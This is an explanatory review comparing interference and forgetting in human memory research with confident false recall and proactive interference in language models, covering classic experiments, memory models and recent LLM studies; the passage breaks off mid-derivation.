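# Interference, the fan effect and false recall in human memory, compared with confabulation in language models

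## Memory as association, in people and in language models

One reason people forget is interference, which makes a memory harder to retrieve when other memories resemble it or are triggered by the same cue. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also retrieve facts they learned earlier, and they also make false claims with confidence. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these two kinds of error have a common explanation.

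A woman who changed her phone number last month writes the old number on a form, though she has learned the new one and would probably give it if asked again a minute later. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a different sort of error, made by language models. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist who is known in his field but hardly outside it. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods and placed the work at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave one about algorithms for playing games, at MIT in 2007. All three titles sound right for the field, but the titles and the years are wrong.

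The woman had learned the old phone number, and it was once correct, whereas Kalai never wrote a dissertation under any of the three titles. If interference explains the chatbots' answers, the parts must have come from other stored material, such as the names of other computer scientists and dissertations.

### Cues, associations and interference

A cue is anything that prompts a retrieval, such as a word, a name, a question or a blank on a form. An association is a stored link from a cue to a response, such as the link from a person to a place. Retrieval becomes harder when one cue is linked to several responses, and experimenters can produce this effect with word pairs. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* reviews a design in which people first study a list of pairs such as house–rent. They then study a second list, where some pairs give an old cue a new response (house–lease)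 and others share nothing with the first list. When later shown a cue and asked for its first-list response, people do worse on "house" than on cues that appeared only in the first list.

This is retroactive interference, in which later learning impairs memory for earlier learning. In proactive interference, earlier learning impairs memory for later learning. The phone number is an example, as is the teacher in *Hypothesized Mechanisms Through Which Exercise May Attenuate Memory Interference* who calls a new student by a former student's name. Researchers look for two signs of interference, both described in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*. One is poorer recall for pairs in which the cue stayed the same but the response changed than for control pairs with new cues. The other is an intrusion, like the one the woman with the form produced,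 in which a person gives the response that belongs to the other list.

Both of the opening errors are errors of recall, in which the person or the model has to produce the response. In a recognition task, the experimenter instead shows an item and asks whether it was on the studied list, and the person answers "old" or "new". A hit is an "old" answer to a studied item, and a false alarm is an "old" answer to an unstudied one. Measuring memory requires both rates, because someone who always answers "old" can get a perfect hit rate without remembering any of the list.

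What a recognition test measures depends on its unstudied items. Suppose a list puts the lawyer in the park and the sailor in the bank. These studied pairs are targets. "The lawyer is in the bank" is a recombined foil, an unstudied pair that joins parts of two studied pairs. Every word in it is familiar, so people can reject it only by remembering which person went with which place. A pair made of entirely new words would be much easier to reject.

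### How a language model retrieves a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes an answer by predicting one token after another. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) describes an idealised case in which a model has to continue the words "Michael Jordan plays". The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer of the network updates that vector by adding to its numbers. Some directions in the space of possible vectors represent properties of the thing being discussed.

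An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A multilayer perceptron then works on that position alone. Its first matrix of weights responds to the combination of the two names, and an activation function suppresses weak or accidental matches. Its second matrix adds whatever training has linked to the full name, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head carries this information to the last position in the text, and "basketball" becomes the likely next token.

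In the terms of memory research, the full name is the cue and the second matrix holds the association. None of these steps checks whether the association is true. Training can leave a false link in the weights, and the same multiplication will retrieve it, which is partly why Beckmann prefers the term "feature recall" to "factual recall".

Unlike the example, where each property has its own neuron, real models store more properties than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. A fact also does not seem to have a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports a search, in two models of about eight billion parameters, for the smallest set of layers sufficient to retrieve a given fact. The layers in these sets were often not consecutive, and for most facts at least one alternative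 set worked as well. Retrieval can also involve selecting among competing facts, which is how *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes recall in four models when the right answer depends on a stated year. Such selection resembles the house–rent experiment much more than a table lookup would.

### Two stores: the weights and the context window

When a language model recalls which sport Michael Jordan played, the fact comes from its weights, the parameters that are set in training and normally stay fixed while the model answers. The model's second store is its context window, which holds the text it is currently processing, including the question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the first store parametric memory and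 the second activation memory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, reads the text and computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. Later tokens use the key to find this token and retrieve the information in its value. These vectors last as long as the text remains in the window, and the weights don't change.

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) adds a third category for external stores such as databases. This makes little difference here, because a search result typically reaches the model as more text in the context window.

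What a language model learned in training can conflict with what its prompt says. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that assert, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. The cue "Poland" has two associated answers, one from training and one from the prompt. On average, the models gave the memorised answer in 30% of cases about capitals, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company founders. Larger models gave it more often, though results varied a great deal between model families. They also varied with the wording of the question, which alone moved the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points in one model, Qwen3-14B. Models therefore cannot be said to have a fixed preference for either source.

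The low figure for founders also needs careful interpretation. Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without a false statement in front, and some of the smaller models could recall little or nothing. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models scored zero on book authors. When a model's weights hold no answer, nothing competes with the false statement in the context. All but the smallest models knew capitals and official languages well, so on those questions the recalled answer did compete with the context.

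Most tests of language models that borrow their design from psychology present the study material in the context window. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, put a list of facts of the form "The person is in the location" into the prompt and then ask the model about targets and recombined foils. They note that the studied facts "exist only in the context". This method is useful because the experimenter decides what the model studies, how often and in what order, much as in a laboratory experiment with people.

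Confabulation about little-known people and topics involves what a model has stored in its weights, which nobody outside the developer can control. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, with no references in the prompt to copy. They had no access to the training text, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appeared there. In 37 of the 38 models, recall was better for topics with more published work. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references in political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, under different years.

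Findings about how a language model recalls its context may not apply to what is stored in its weights, or the reverse. If a model wrongly accepts "the lawyer is in the bank" after reading twenty such sentences, it has confused items in its context. Finding out whether training has blurred one scholar's dissertation with another's takes a separate experiment. Some tasks draw on both stores. A model that reads the words "bed", "rest" and "tired" may later wrongly identify "sleep" as one of them. The list was in the context, but the knowledge that these words belong together came from the weights.

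### "Confabulation" and "hallucination"

The usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehood is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A language model has no sensory experience, so the word wrongly implies that it perceives things. They propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory with no intention to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know the word. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also use "confabulation" for text models but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke.

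When applied to people, "confabulation" mainly describes patients with severe memory loss who fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. Healthy people can do something similar when asked. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) borrows a method called provoked confabulation, in which people answer questions they don't know the answer to. One such answer, about rules for American retirement accounts, used all the right financial terms but invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. The three dissertation titles are also plausible but invented.

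Not everyone accepts replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". *Confabulation* (2024) points out that both words are human analogies taken from psychiatry, so switching between them does not remove the anthropomorphism. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred a third word, "fabrication". They keep "hallucination" for all confident errors and limit "confabulation" to those that persist however the question is rephrased or the sampling of the answer is adjusted. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

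*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* also defines confabulation narrowly, but in nearly the opposite way. It counts an answer as a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. Kim and colleagues' test would class this error as a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, because the model gives the right answer on some attempts.

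The broad sense of confabulation, a false statement produced as if remembered and without intent to deceive, is more useful for a comparison with human memory because it applies to both people and models and leaves the cause open. The narrow senses assume either that the knowledge is missing or that it is merely unreliable, which is part of what an interference account would have to explain.

### Three grades of analogy

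Claims that a model's memory is "like" a person's can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate three grades of analogy.

The weakest similarity is a shared direction of effect, meaning that a change that makes people's memory worse also makes the model's worse. Cao and colleagues found this when studied facts overlapped, although the models were more accurate than people. Even this similarity can fail. People remember items at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle, but the models did not at the list lengths tested. A shared direction is also fairly weak evidence, because almost any system with limited capacity will do worse as similar items accumulate.

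A stronger analogy requires the same quantitative form. In ACT-R, a widely used computational theory of human cognition, the strength of the link from a cue to a fact falls with the logarithm of the number of facts attached to that cue. Going from one fact to two therefore costs as much as going from four to eight. If a language model lost the same amount with every single fact added, it would match people in direction and not in form. To make such comparisons possible, Cao and colleagues compute an evidence score for each test question *q* from the model's output probabilities:

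$$a(q) = \log \frac{P(\text{old} \mid q)}{P(\text{new} \mid q)}$$

A positive score favours "old" and a negative score favours "new". A model that gives "old" a probability of 0.9 and "new" 0.1 scores about 2.2 in natural logarithms. The score plays the role of activation in ACT-R, but its inventors rightly do not assume that the two share a mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same curve. In the study of scholarly references, Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that they had motivated by overlapping storage, and they say that their data are consistent with that curve but do not rule out others.

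The strongest analogy would be a shared mechanism, in which the steps inside the model correspond to the steps in human memory. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to look inside the model and, better still, intervene. *Do I Know This Entity?* identifies internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as a person or a film. Adjusting these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it recognised, or invent attributes for entities it did not. This is evidence about a cause in the model, but that cause has not yet been matched to a step in human memory.

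de Boer and colleagues doubt that the mechanism is shared in the case of confabulation. In patients they trace it to failures in monitoring, in dating memories and in keeping track of their source. A language model has no such editor to lose, and its errors come out of ordinary next-token prediction. The argument is persuasive against any claim that a chatbot resembles a patient with brain damage. It has less force against a more modest claim, that people and models both store many associations in overlapping form and that the overlap itself causes errors. The modest claim also has consequences that an experiment could check. If it is correct, the pieces of a false dissertation title should come disproportionately from scholars whose names and fields lie close to Kalai's.

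## Proactive and retroactive interference in people

MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, credits the first experiments on interference in people to John Bergström, who in 1893 timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. He then shuffled the deck, moved the piles to new places and had the same people sort the cards again. The second sort took considerably longer, and people kept putting cards where the old piles had been. When the second deck had different words or pictures, they slowed down very little, so tiredness could not be the reason.

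Bergström had found proactive interference, and in 1900 Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker reported retroactive interference. People who studied a second list of nonsense syllables remembered the first list worse than people who had nothing to do before the test. Most research on interference over the next sixty years dealt with the retroactive kind, and much of it used pairs of words or syllables.

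### The A-B, A-C design

The earlier pairs house–rent and house–lease follow what psychologists call the A-B, A-C design. A is the cue, B is its response in the first list and C is its response in the second.

The first list has perhaps ten pairs, which people often study until they can give every response correctly once. The test comes between a minute and several days after the second list. Asking for the first list's responses (B) measures retroactive interference, and asking for the second list's (C) measures proactive interference. Both measurements need a control group that learns the tested pairs without the competing ones.

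| Group | First list | Second list | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive interference | house–rent | house–lease | house–? (first list) |
| Control | house–rent | table–cook, or rest | house–? (first list) |
| Proactive interference | house–rent | house–lease | house–? (second list) |
| Control | earth–round, or rest | house–lease | house–? (second list) |

The choice between rest and an unrelated list as the comparison matters because even an unrelated second list can make people worse at recalling the first, as in a 1964 experiment that MacLeod cites. If people recall eight of ten responses after a rest, seven after an unrelated list and four after a list with the same cues, the shared cues account for three of the four lost responses, and learning anything further accounts for the fourth. When the second list mixes pairs that reuse cues with unrelated pairs, as in the version described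 earlier, each person serves as their own control.

### Competition and unlearning

Early in the twentieth century, most psychologists assumed that memories fade when people do not use them. John McGeoch challenged this idea in 1932. According to *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004), he argued that forgetting, like the physical decline of old age, is caused by what happens over time and not by time itself. He proposed that responses learned to the same cue compete during recall, and that the stronger response tends to be the one recalled.

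His theory also included context. While people learn, they form associations with the room, their mood and other surroundings, all of which can change. In a 1951 experiment that supports this idea, people recalled a first list better if they had learned the second list in a different room.

Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, point out that the competition theory assumes that learning house–lease leaves the strength of house–rent unchanged. On this theory, people fail to recall "rent" because the newer association outcompetes the older one.

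In 1940, Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin questioned whether competition alone explains retroactive interference. They varied how many times people practised a second list before returning to the first. More practice produced more interference, as competition predicts. But suppose people learn house–rent and then house–lease. If they fail to recall "rent" because "lease" competes with it, they should also say "lease" by mistake more often as they practise the second list. Such intrusions instead became rarer with practice. Melton and Irwin concluded that a second process was involved, which they first called "Factor X" and then identified as unlearning. While people learn house–lease, "rent" keeps coming to mind, but it is now wrong and goes unrewarded, so its association with "house" weakens.

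Intrusions are an imperfect measure of competition. Someone who has practised the second list many times may also know better which list "lease" came from, and so withhold it. The competition then continues without producing a visible error.

Unlearning can affect only the first list, because no third list follows the second. Retroactive interference should therefore exceed proactive interference when people take the test soon after learning. MacLeod reports that Melton and a colleague found this in 1941 with lists that people learned in order, and that McGeoch and Benton Underwood found a weaker effect with word pairs.

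### Asking for both responses

In 1954 George Briggs showed people the cue during and after second-list learning and asked for the first response that came to mind. People gave first-list responses less often as learning went on. This could mean that they were losing those responses, but it could equally mean that the new ones came to mind sooner. A more direct test would remove the competition between responses and check whether any interference remained.

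In 1959, Jean Barnes and Underwood changed the instruction and asked people for both responses to each cue, so that nobody had to choose between "rent" and "lease". If competition were the only problem, people should have been able to give both, however well they had learned the second list. Instead, as they practised the second list, they recalled more of its responses and fewer from the first. Barnes and Underwood compared the decline in first-list recall to extinction in animals, where a rat stops pressing a bar that no longer delivers food but may start again after a rest. MacLeod notes that they did not take it to mean that the old response had vanished.

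That comparison also seemed to explain the effects of delay. If "rent" recovers on its own after the second list, as an extinguished habit does, its proactive interference with "lease" will grow over time. By the end of the 1950s, the theory appeared to account for nearly all the findings.

Evidence against the theory appeared within a few years. Mensink and Raaijmakers list several experiments from the 1960s that found proactive interference even when people could give both responses. Neither half of the theory can explain that result, because nothing came after the second list to cause unlearning, and the test was supposed to remove competition. Researchers also had trouble finding the recovery of old responses with the same test. A person's chance of recalling "rent" was also independent of whether that person recalled "lease". If learning the new response weakens the old one, people should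 lose the old response most often for the cues whose new responses they learned best.

Leo Postman and two colleagues suggested in 1968 that people suppress the whole set of first-list responses while learning the second list, and that the suppression wears off slowly. Their explanation did not require individual associations to be damaged, though Postman never specified how the suppression worked.

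### A model without unlearning

Mensink and Raaijmakers returned to something close to McGeoch's original theory and put it in mathematical form. In their model each studied pair leaves a separate memory, and nothing that people learn later alters it. The link from "house" to the memory of house–rent has a strength proportional to study time:

$$S = b\,t$$

Here *t* is the number of seconds spent on the pair and *b* is the amount of associative information stored per second. This associative strength does not decline with time. Recall depends on it and on a second strength, which comes from the match between the context at the test and the context stored with the pair. Recall also depends on how strongly the same cues lead to other memories.

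The model treats context as a large pool of elements, of which only some are active at any moment. Active elements drop out at a rate β and inactive ones come in at a rate γ. If *K* elements belong to the stored context of a pair, and *A*(0) of them are active at the start, then the number still active after a time *t* is on average

$$A(t) = A(0)\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)t} + K\,\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}\left(1-e^{-(\beta+\gamma)t}\right)$$

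Suppose a person stores 20 context elements with house–lease, all of them active during study, and that one fifth of the whole pool is active at any time. The match, meaning the number of stored elements that are currently active, is 20 immediately after study and drifts down towards 4. The match for house–rent, which the person learned earlier, has already fallen part of the way, so "lease" has a large advantage right after the second list. A few days later both matches are close to 4, so "lease" is harder to retrieve and "rent" competes with it on nearly equal terms.

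The model reproduces the result of Barnes and Underwood because practice strengthens the second-list memory, so a search that starts from "house" keeps finding it in place of the first, even when the test asks for both responses. The model also produces proactive interference that grows with delay, and independence between the two responses. Mensink and Raaijmakers used one set of parameter values throughout and aimed to match the direction of each result, not the exact numbers. They showed that these findings can be explained without unlearning, but not that unlearning never happens.

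### Delay and the balance between the two kinds

Immediately after people learn the second list, retroactive interference is strong and proactive interference is small or absent. With delay, retroactive interference weakens and proactive interference grows. In a 1948 experiment, Underwood had people learn two lists with the same cues in quick succession. After five hours, they recalled the second list better than the first. Between five hours and two days, they forgot some of the second list but none of the first, and at two days they recalled both equally well.

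Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *Buildup and release from proactive interference*, describe Underwood's 1945 explanation, which works alongside competition. Shortly after learning, people can easily tell the lists apart because one is clearly more recent. As both lists get older, the difference in age becomes harder to judge. Their example is a politician who favours tax increases in one interview and tax cuts in a later one. A voter may remember both interviews and still get the politician's current position wrong, because she no longer knows which interview came last.

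Several findings fit this explanation. Proactive interference shrinks when three days separate the two lists, or when people are tested on the first list before they study the second. It can even reverse. In experiments from 2013, people who noticed during study that a cue had a new response, and remembered the change at the test, recalled the new response better than they recalled control pairs. People who noticed the change but later forgot it recalled the new response worse than control pairs. A shared cue therefore need not cause interference if the person has stored the order of events along with the responses.

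Interference also depends on the type of test. Rosa Heine, working in Müller's laboratory, reported in 1914 that retroactive interference was large when people had to recall syllables and absent when they only had to recognise them. Later work found some retroactive interference in recognition, but MacLeod cites a 1977 study in which proactive interference built up only in recall. A recognition test supplies the response, so the person does not have to search for it among competing responses.

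### Underwood's reanalysis of 1957

Most early studies of forgetting tested recall after one day, and their results varied widely. People studied a list until they could recall it perfectly once. By the next day, they had forgotten about 20% of it in some studies and nearly 80% in others. The studies used similar materials and similar participants, mostly college students.

In 1957 Underwood gathered studies for which he could find out how many lists people had learned before the one being tested. That number explained nearly all of the disagreement between their results. According to Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference*, people who had learned only one list recalled 70–80% of it after 24 hours, while people who had learned twenty earlier lists recalled about 20% of the latest. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose steep forgetting curve of 1885 became the standard picture, had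 tested only himself and had learned a vast number of lists. Underwood thought studies like this had overestimated normal forgetting perhaps threefold.

He argued that proactive interference also explains most of the remaining 20%. A student who learns one list in the laboratory has a lifetime of earlier learning that could interfere with it, but only one day of later learning before the test.

Wixted regards this last step as a mistake, citing experiments that Underwood later helped to run. In one, from 1960, people learned either three-letter words or meaningless three-letter strings. The words had many more associations from everyday life and should have suffered more interference from old learning, yet people forgot both at the same rate. In another, learning the first list in one sitting produced proactive interference, but spreading the learning over four days did not. Underwood's 1957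 collection had included only studies in which people learned the earlier lists in one sitting. Since people pick up most everyday knowledge over long periods, the twenty-list result may describe forgetting in the laboratory far better than forgetting in everyday life.

### Similarity and release from interference

Müller and Pilzecker had claimed that similarity between the two sets of material made no difference. Edward Robinson tested this in 1920 by giving 15 people four-digit numbers to study, followed by one of five activities: studying more numbers, multiplying numbers, studying consonants, studying poetry, or reading prose. Recall of the original numbers was considerably worse after studying more numbers than after the other activities.

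The effect of similarity depends on whether the cues or the responses are similar. Charles Osgood combined the two in 1949 in a diagram known as the transfer and retroaction surface. When the cues in the two lists are unrelated, the second list has little effect whatever its responses are. When the cues are identical, identical responses help because they amount to extra practice, unrelated responses hurt, and opposed responses hurt most. Similar responses to the same cue do less harm than unrelated ones. Mensink and Raaijmakers include this pattern among the basic results their model predicts.

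Interference also depends on similarity over much shorter periods. In 1959 Lloyd and Margaret Peterson read people three consonants, had them count backwards to prevent rehearsal, and asked for the consonants after 3 to 18 seconds. Recall fell from almost perfect to below 10%. This looked like rapid fading until 1962, when Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood examined the first few trials separately and found that a single earlier trial was enough to harm recall, and that each further trial harmed it more.

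Delos Wickens used this task to find out what counts as similar. People might receive the names of three fruits on each of the first three trials, and their recall would decline from trial to trial. On the fourth trial, some people received three more fruits and others received three animals. Recall was much better for the animals, an effect Wickens called release from proactive interference. In his 1970 review, changes of meaning, such as a new category, produced a large release, while changes in word length typically did not. The amount of release could therefore indicate which properties people use to store a word.

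That interpretation assumes that release happens when people store the new words. John Gardiner, Fergus Craik and J. Birtwistle cast doubt on it in 1972. They presented three games on each of four trials, using outdoor games on the first three trials and indoor games on the fourth. People did not benefit from the change unless someone pointed it out. They showed release whether they learned of it before studying the fourth set or only afterwards, when the test began. The later hint could not have altered how people had stored the games, so it must have helped them search their memory.

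### Forgetting that retrieval causes

Recalling one memory can impair others. In a 1970 experiment, people studied seven words from each of seven categories and then received the category names one at a time. The later a category came in the test, the fewer of its words they recalled.

In 1994, Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork isolated a related effect, which they called retrieval-induced forgetting. A person studies pairs such as tree–oak, tree–birch and metal–iron, then practises recalling some words from some categories, with prompts such as "tree–o__". Practice improves recall of "oak", but at the final test the person is worse at recalling "birch" than "iron", although she practised neither. Experimenters now usually ask for the unpractised words first, so that saying "oak" during the test cannot be the reason she fails to recall "birch".

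One explanation is competition, in which practice has made "oak" stronger, so it competes with "birch" during recall. Anderson prefers inhibition, a process that weakens "birch" itself because it came up as a rival during practice. Unlike competition, inhibition predicts that a new cue, such as a hint about white bark, should also be less effective, even though it does not lead to "oak". MacLeod grants that considerable evidence supports some form of inhibition, but he and other critics he cites find it inconclusive.

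### Consolidation

Competition, unlearning and inhibition all concern memories that share a cue. According to the older consolidation view, which Müller and Pilzecker proposed in 1900, a new memory needs time to become stable. Until then, other mental activity can disrupt it, even if that activity doesn't resemble what the person learned. In one of their experiments, people studied a list of syllable pairs and then a second list either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. When tested after an hour and a half, people with the 17-second gap remembered the first list worse than those with the 6-minute gap.

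Sleep provides a natural test of interference, because a sleeping person learns very little. In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students live in the laboratory and learn nonsense syllables at various times of day and night. The students forgot much less over a period of sleep than over the same period awake. Bruce Ekstrand confirmed the benefit in a larger study in 1967. His participants learned an A-B list and then an A-C list, and either slept for eight hours or stayed awake. Those who slept remembered both lists better. This is hard to explain if forgetting comes from competition between the lists, because sleep preserved the competing responses too.

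Wixted builds on these results to argue that psychologists have concentrated on the wrong kind of interference, because most of what people do between learning something and needing it shares no cue with what they learned. He proposes that forming any new memory uses limited resources in the hippocampus, a brain structure that new memories depend on, leaving fewer for recent memories. One piece of evidence is that people who drink alcohol after studying a list remember it better than people who stay sober, although they remember little of what they learn while drunk. Wixted argues that alcohol protects recent memories by preventing new ones from forming.

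The shape of the forgetting curve suggests the same thing. Real curves are closer to a power function, *R*(*t*) = *at*<sup>−*b*</sup>, in which the proportion lost each hour keeps shrinking, than to an exponential, *R*(*t*) = *ae*<sup>−*bt*</sup>, in which it stays constant. On an exponential curve, a person who dropped from 80% to 40% in one hour would drop to 20% in the next. On a power curve with *b* at 0.5, a person loses 29% of what remains between the first hour and the second, and 18% between the second and the third. Memories that become more stable with age would produce such a curve, but so would a mixture of some memories that always fade quickly and others that always fade slowly. Wixted accepts that the curve alone can't settle which explanation is right.

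Wixted's case is weakest for word pairs with shared cues. If young memories are fragile, an A-C list should do more harm soon after the A-B list than a day later. In a 1956 experiment, people learned the A-C list 0, 24 or 48 hours after the A-B list and were tested at 48 hours. They recalled most when they learned the second list at 24 hours. Wixted attributes the lower recall at 0 hours to disrupted consolidation and at 48 hours to competition between the lists. The original analysis found no significant effect, but he found one with a different statistical test. When the same researchers used unrelated lists, interference grew steadily with the delay before the second list, the opposite of what consolidation predicts. Wixted concedes that no interference theory explains that result.

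### Erased or only blocked

When a person cannot recall "rent", the second list may have effectively destroyed the association, which Bäuml (1996) calls storage loss, or the association may survive but be out of the person's reach, which he calls retrieval failure. Which explanation is correct remains an open question, and the same question arises in the dispute over whether misleading information overwrites an eyewitness's memory of the event.

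The evidence for blocking is good when a memory comes back. The people who heard about the indoor games only at the test had stored those games all along, and they recalled them when given a better cue. A failure to recall is much less informative. When Barnes and Underwood's participants could not produce "rent" even though they were free to give both responses, they may have lost it, or "house" may no longer have been a good enough cue. Experimenters cannot rule out the second explanation, because they cannot try every possible cue.

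Reviewers disagree about whether people unlearn old associations when they learn new ones. MacLeod finds substantial evidence that they do, perhaps through extinction. Wixted cites a 1966 experiment by Norman Slamecka as showing that they do not in the laboratory. He does believe that new learning can permanently damage old memories in another way, and suggests that the outcome may depend on timing. A second list learned immediately after the first may stop the first from ever becoming stable, whereas one learned just before the test may only obstruct it temporarily. If so, waiting or finding a better cue should bring back much of what people lose when the second list comes just before the test, but little of what they lose when it immediately follows the first.

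## Old and new values competing in a model's context window

In the A-B, A-C design, "house" has two responses. A language model's context window can hold hundreds of responses to one cue, and *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) used this to test models for proactive interference. The prompt was a long stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". In the main experiment, each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, in random order except that no category appeared twice in a row. The model then had to give the last value of every category. The category is the cue, and each earlier value is a competing response.

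Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of *n*, the number of values per category:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log n$$

On such a line, accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points with every doubling, so it drops as much between 10 and 20 values as between 100 and 200. Wang and Sun found this decline in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and it was slower in the larger ones. The decline depends on the random order, however. When the values came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model and then collapsed.

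More values also make a longer prompt, which could itself cause the errors. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked about two categories, but less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. Neither prompt length nor the number of competing values per category can explain that drop alone, because both stayed the same. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner control, comparing prompts of equal length with and without earlier values for the variable in question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made no errors on the prompts without them. With eight earlier values, it was right 51% of the time in 20-line prompts and 38% in 80-line prompts, so length made the interference worse but caused no errors by itself.

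### Asking for the first value or the latest

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) extended the test to retroactive interference. They gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Only the question differed, so they tested both kinds of interference on identical material.

With three values per category, the models averaged 94% accuracy on both questions. Average accuracy on first values was still 96% at 50 values, then fell to 73% at 100, 46% at 200 and 25% at 300. On latest values, it fell to 3% at 300. Chattaraj and Raj also scored each model on each question by the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by an average of 70 points.

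Model size accounted for 49% of the variation between models in scores on first values, but only 6% on latest values, which could be chance. Wang and Sun had found a link between size and recall of latest values in a set of 30 open models. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the link doesn't show in their set because it includes more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their results also call for caution because the sizes of commercial models are estimates, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are all listed at 2,500 billion parameters. Neither study found that a longer context window helped.

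Some of the figures for individual models look wrong. Llama-3.2-3B has 0% on first values with three values per category, but 76% with 300. GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score, 186.4, although with 300 values o1 was at 100% and GPT-5 was at 38%, which should have limited GPT-5's score to about 182 at most. Llama 3.2 90B and Llama 3.1 70B have identical scores on both questions. The averages are more reliable because one wrong row among 39 changes them little. For example, leaving out the 0% would raise the first-value average at three values from 94% to 96%.

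### Is this the reverse of human memory?

Chattaraj and Raj describe their result as the opposite of the typical human finding, in which new learning disrupts old learning more than the reverse. People show this pattern on a test right after learning two lists, but Underwood's studies showed that it can disappear within two days and that learning many earlier lists makes proactive interference much stronger. Chattaraj and Raj also note that which effect is stronger depends on the experimental design.

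Unlike in the human experiments, a category in the model experiment has up to 299 competing values, and the model reads each of them once without practice. The question follows immediately, with no equivalent of the two-day delay, while the whole stream is still in the context window. The questions about the first and latest values may also differ in difficulty for a reason that has little to do with interference. The first values appear to be grouped at the start of the stream, and the latest values appear to be scattered among other entries towards the end.

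A direct comparison would require people to read the same stream, but Chattaraj and Raj tested no people. Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study in which people's recall of the latest value stopped getting worse after a certain number of earlier ones, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. This difference in the shape of the curve seems a better candidate for a real contrast than the order of the two kinds of interference. On the order, the evidence supports only the narrow claim that the models reverse the pattern people show on an immediate test of two lists.

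### What the wrong answers contain

When a model gets the latest value wrong, it usually gives either an earlier value of the same category or nothing. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 errors about latest values and 5,409 about first values, including errors from 15 additional models for which they had incomplete data.

| Wrong answer | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
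| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Invented values make up less than 1% of errors on either question. Wang and Sun, however, report that at their highest loads, models increasingly returned values that had never appeared in the stream, so models may start to invent values when a task overloads them. In Guo and colleagues' simpler task, with one variable to report, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 331 of 333 errors and a value from elsewhere in the prompt in the other two.

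It is less clear which old value a model tends to give in place of the latest one. Chattaraj and Raj argue for a bias towards the earliest values, because with three values per category the wrong answers came from early in the sequence. But with three values, only the first and second can be wrong answers. As the number of values grew, the average position of the wrong answers moved to the middle, which random choice among the old values would also produce. Guo and colleagues found a bias towards recent values. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and in each it gave one of the two most recent old values. Wang and Sun saw both patterns, with errors close to the final value at low loads and many among the earliest values at high loads.

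### How attention could produce the errors

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with the key vectors of earlier tokens and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model with a single layer, which copies each value with a probability equal to its weight. Suppose that the current value's score is higher than that of each of *k* old values by Δ. The probability that the model picks the current value from among them is then

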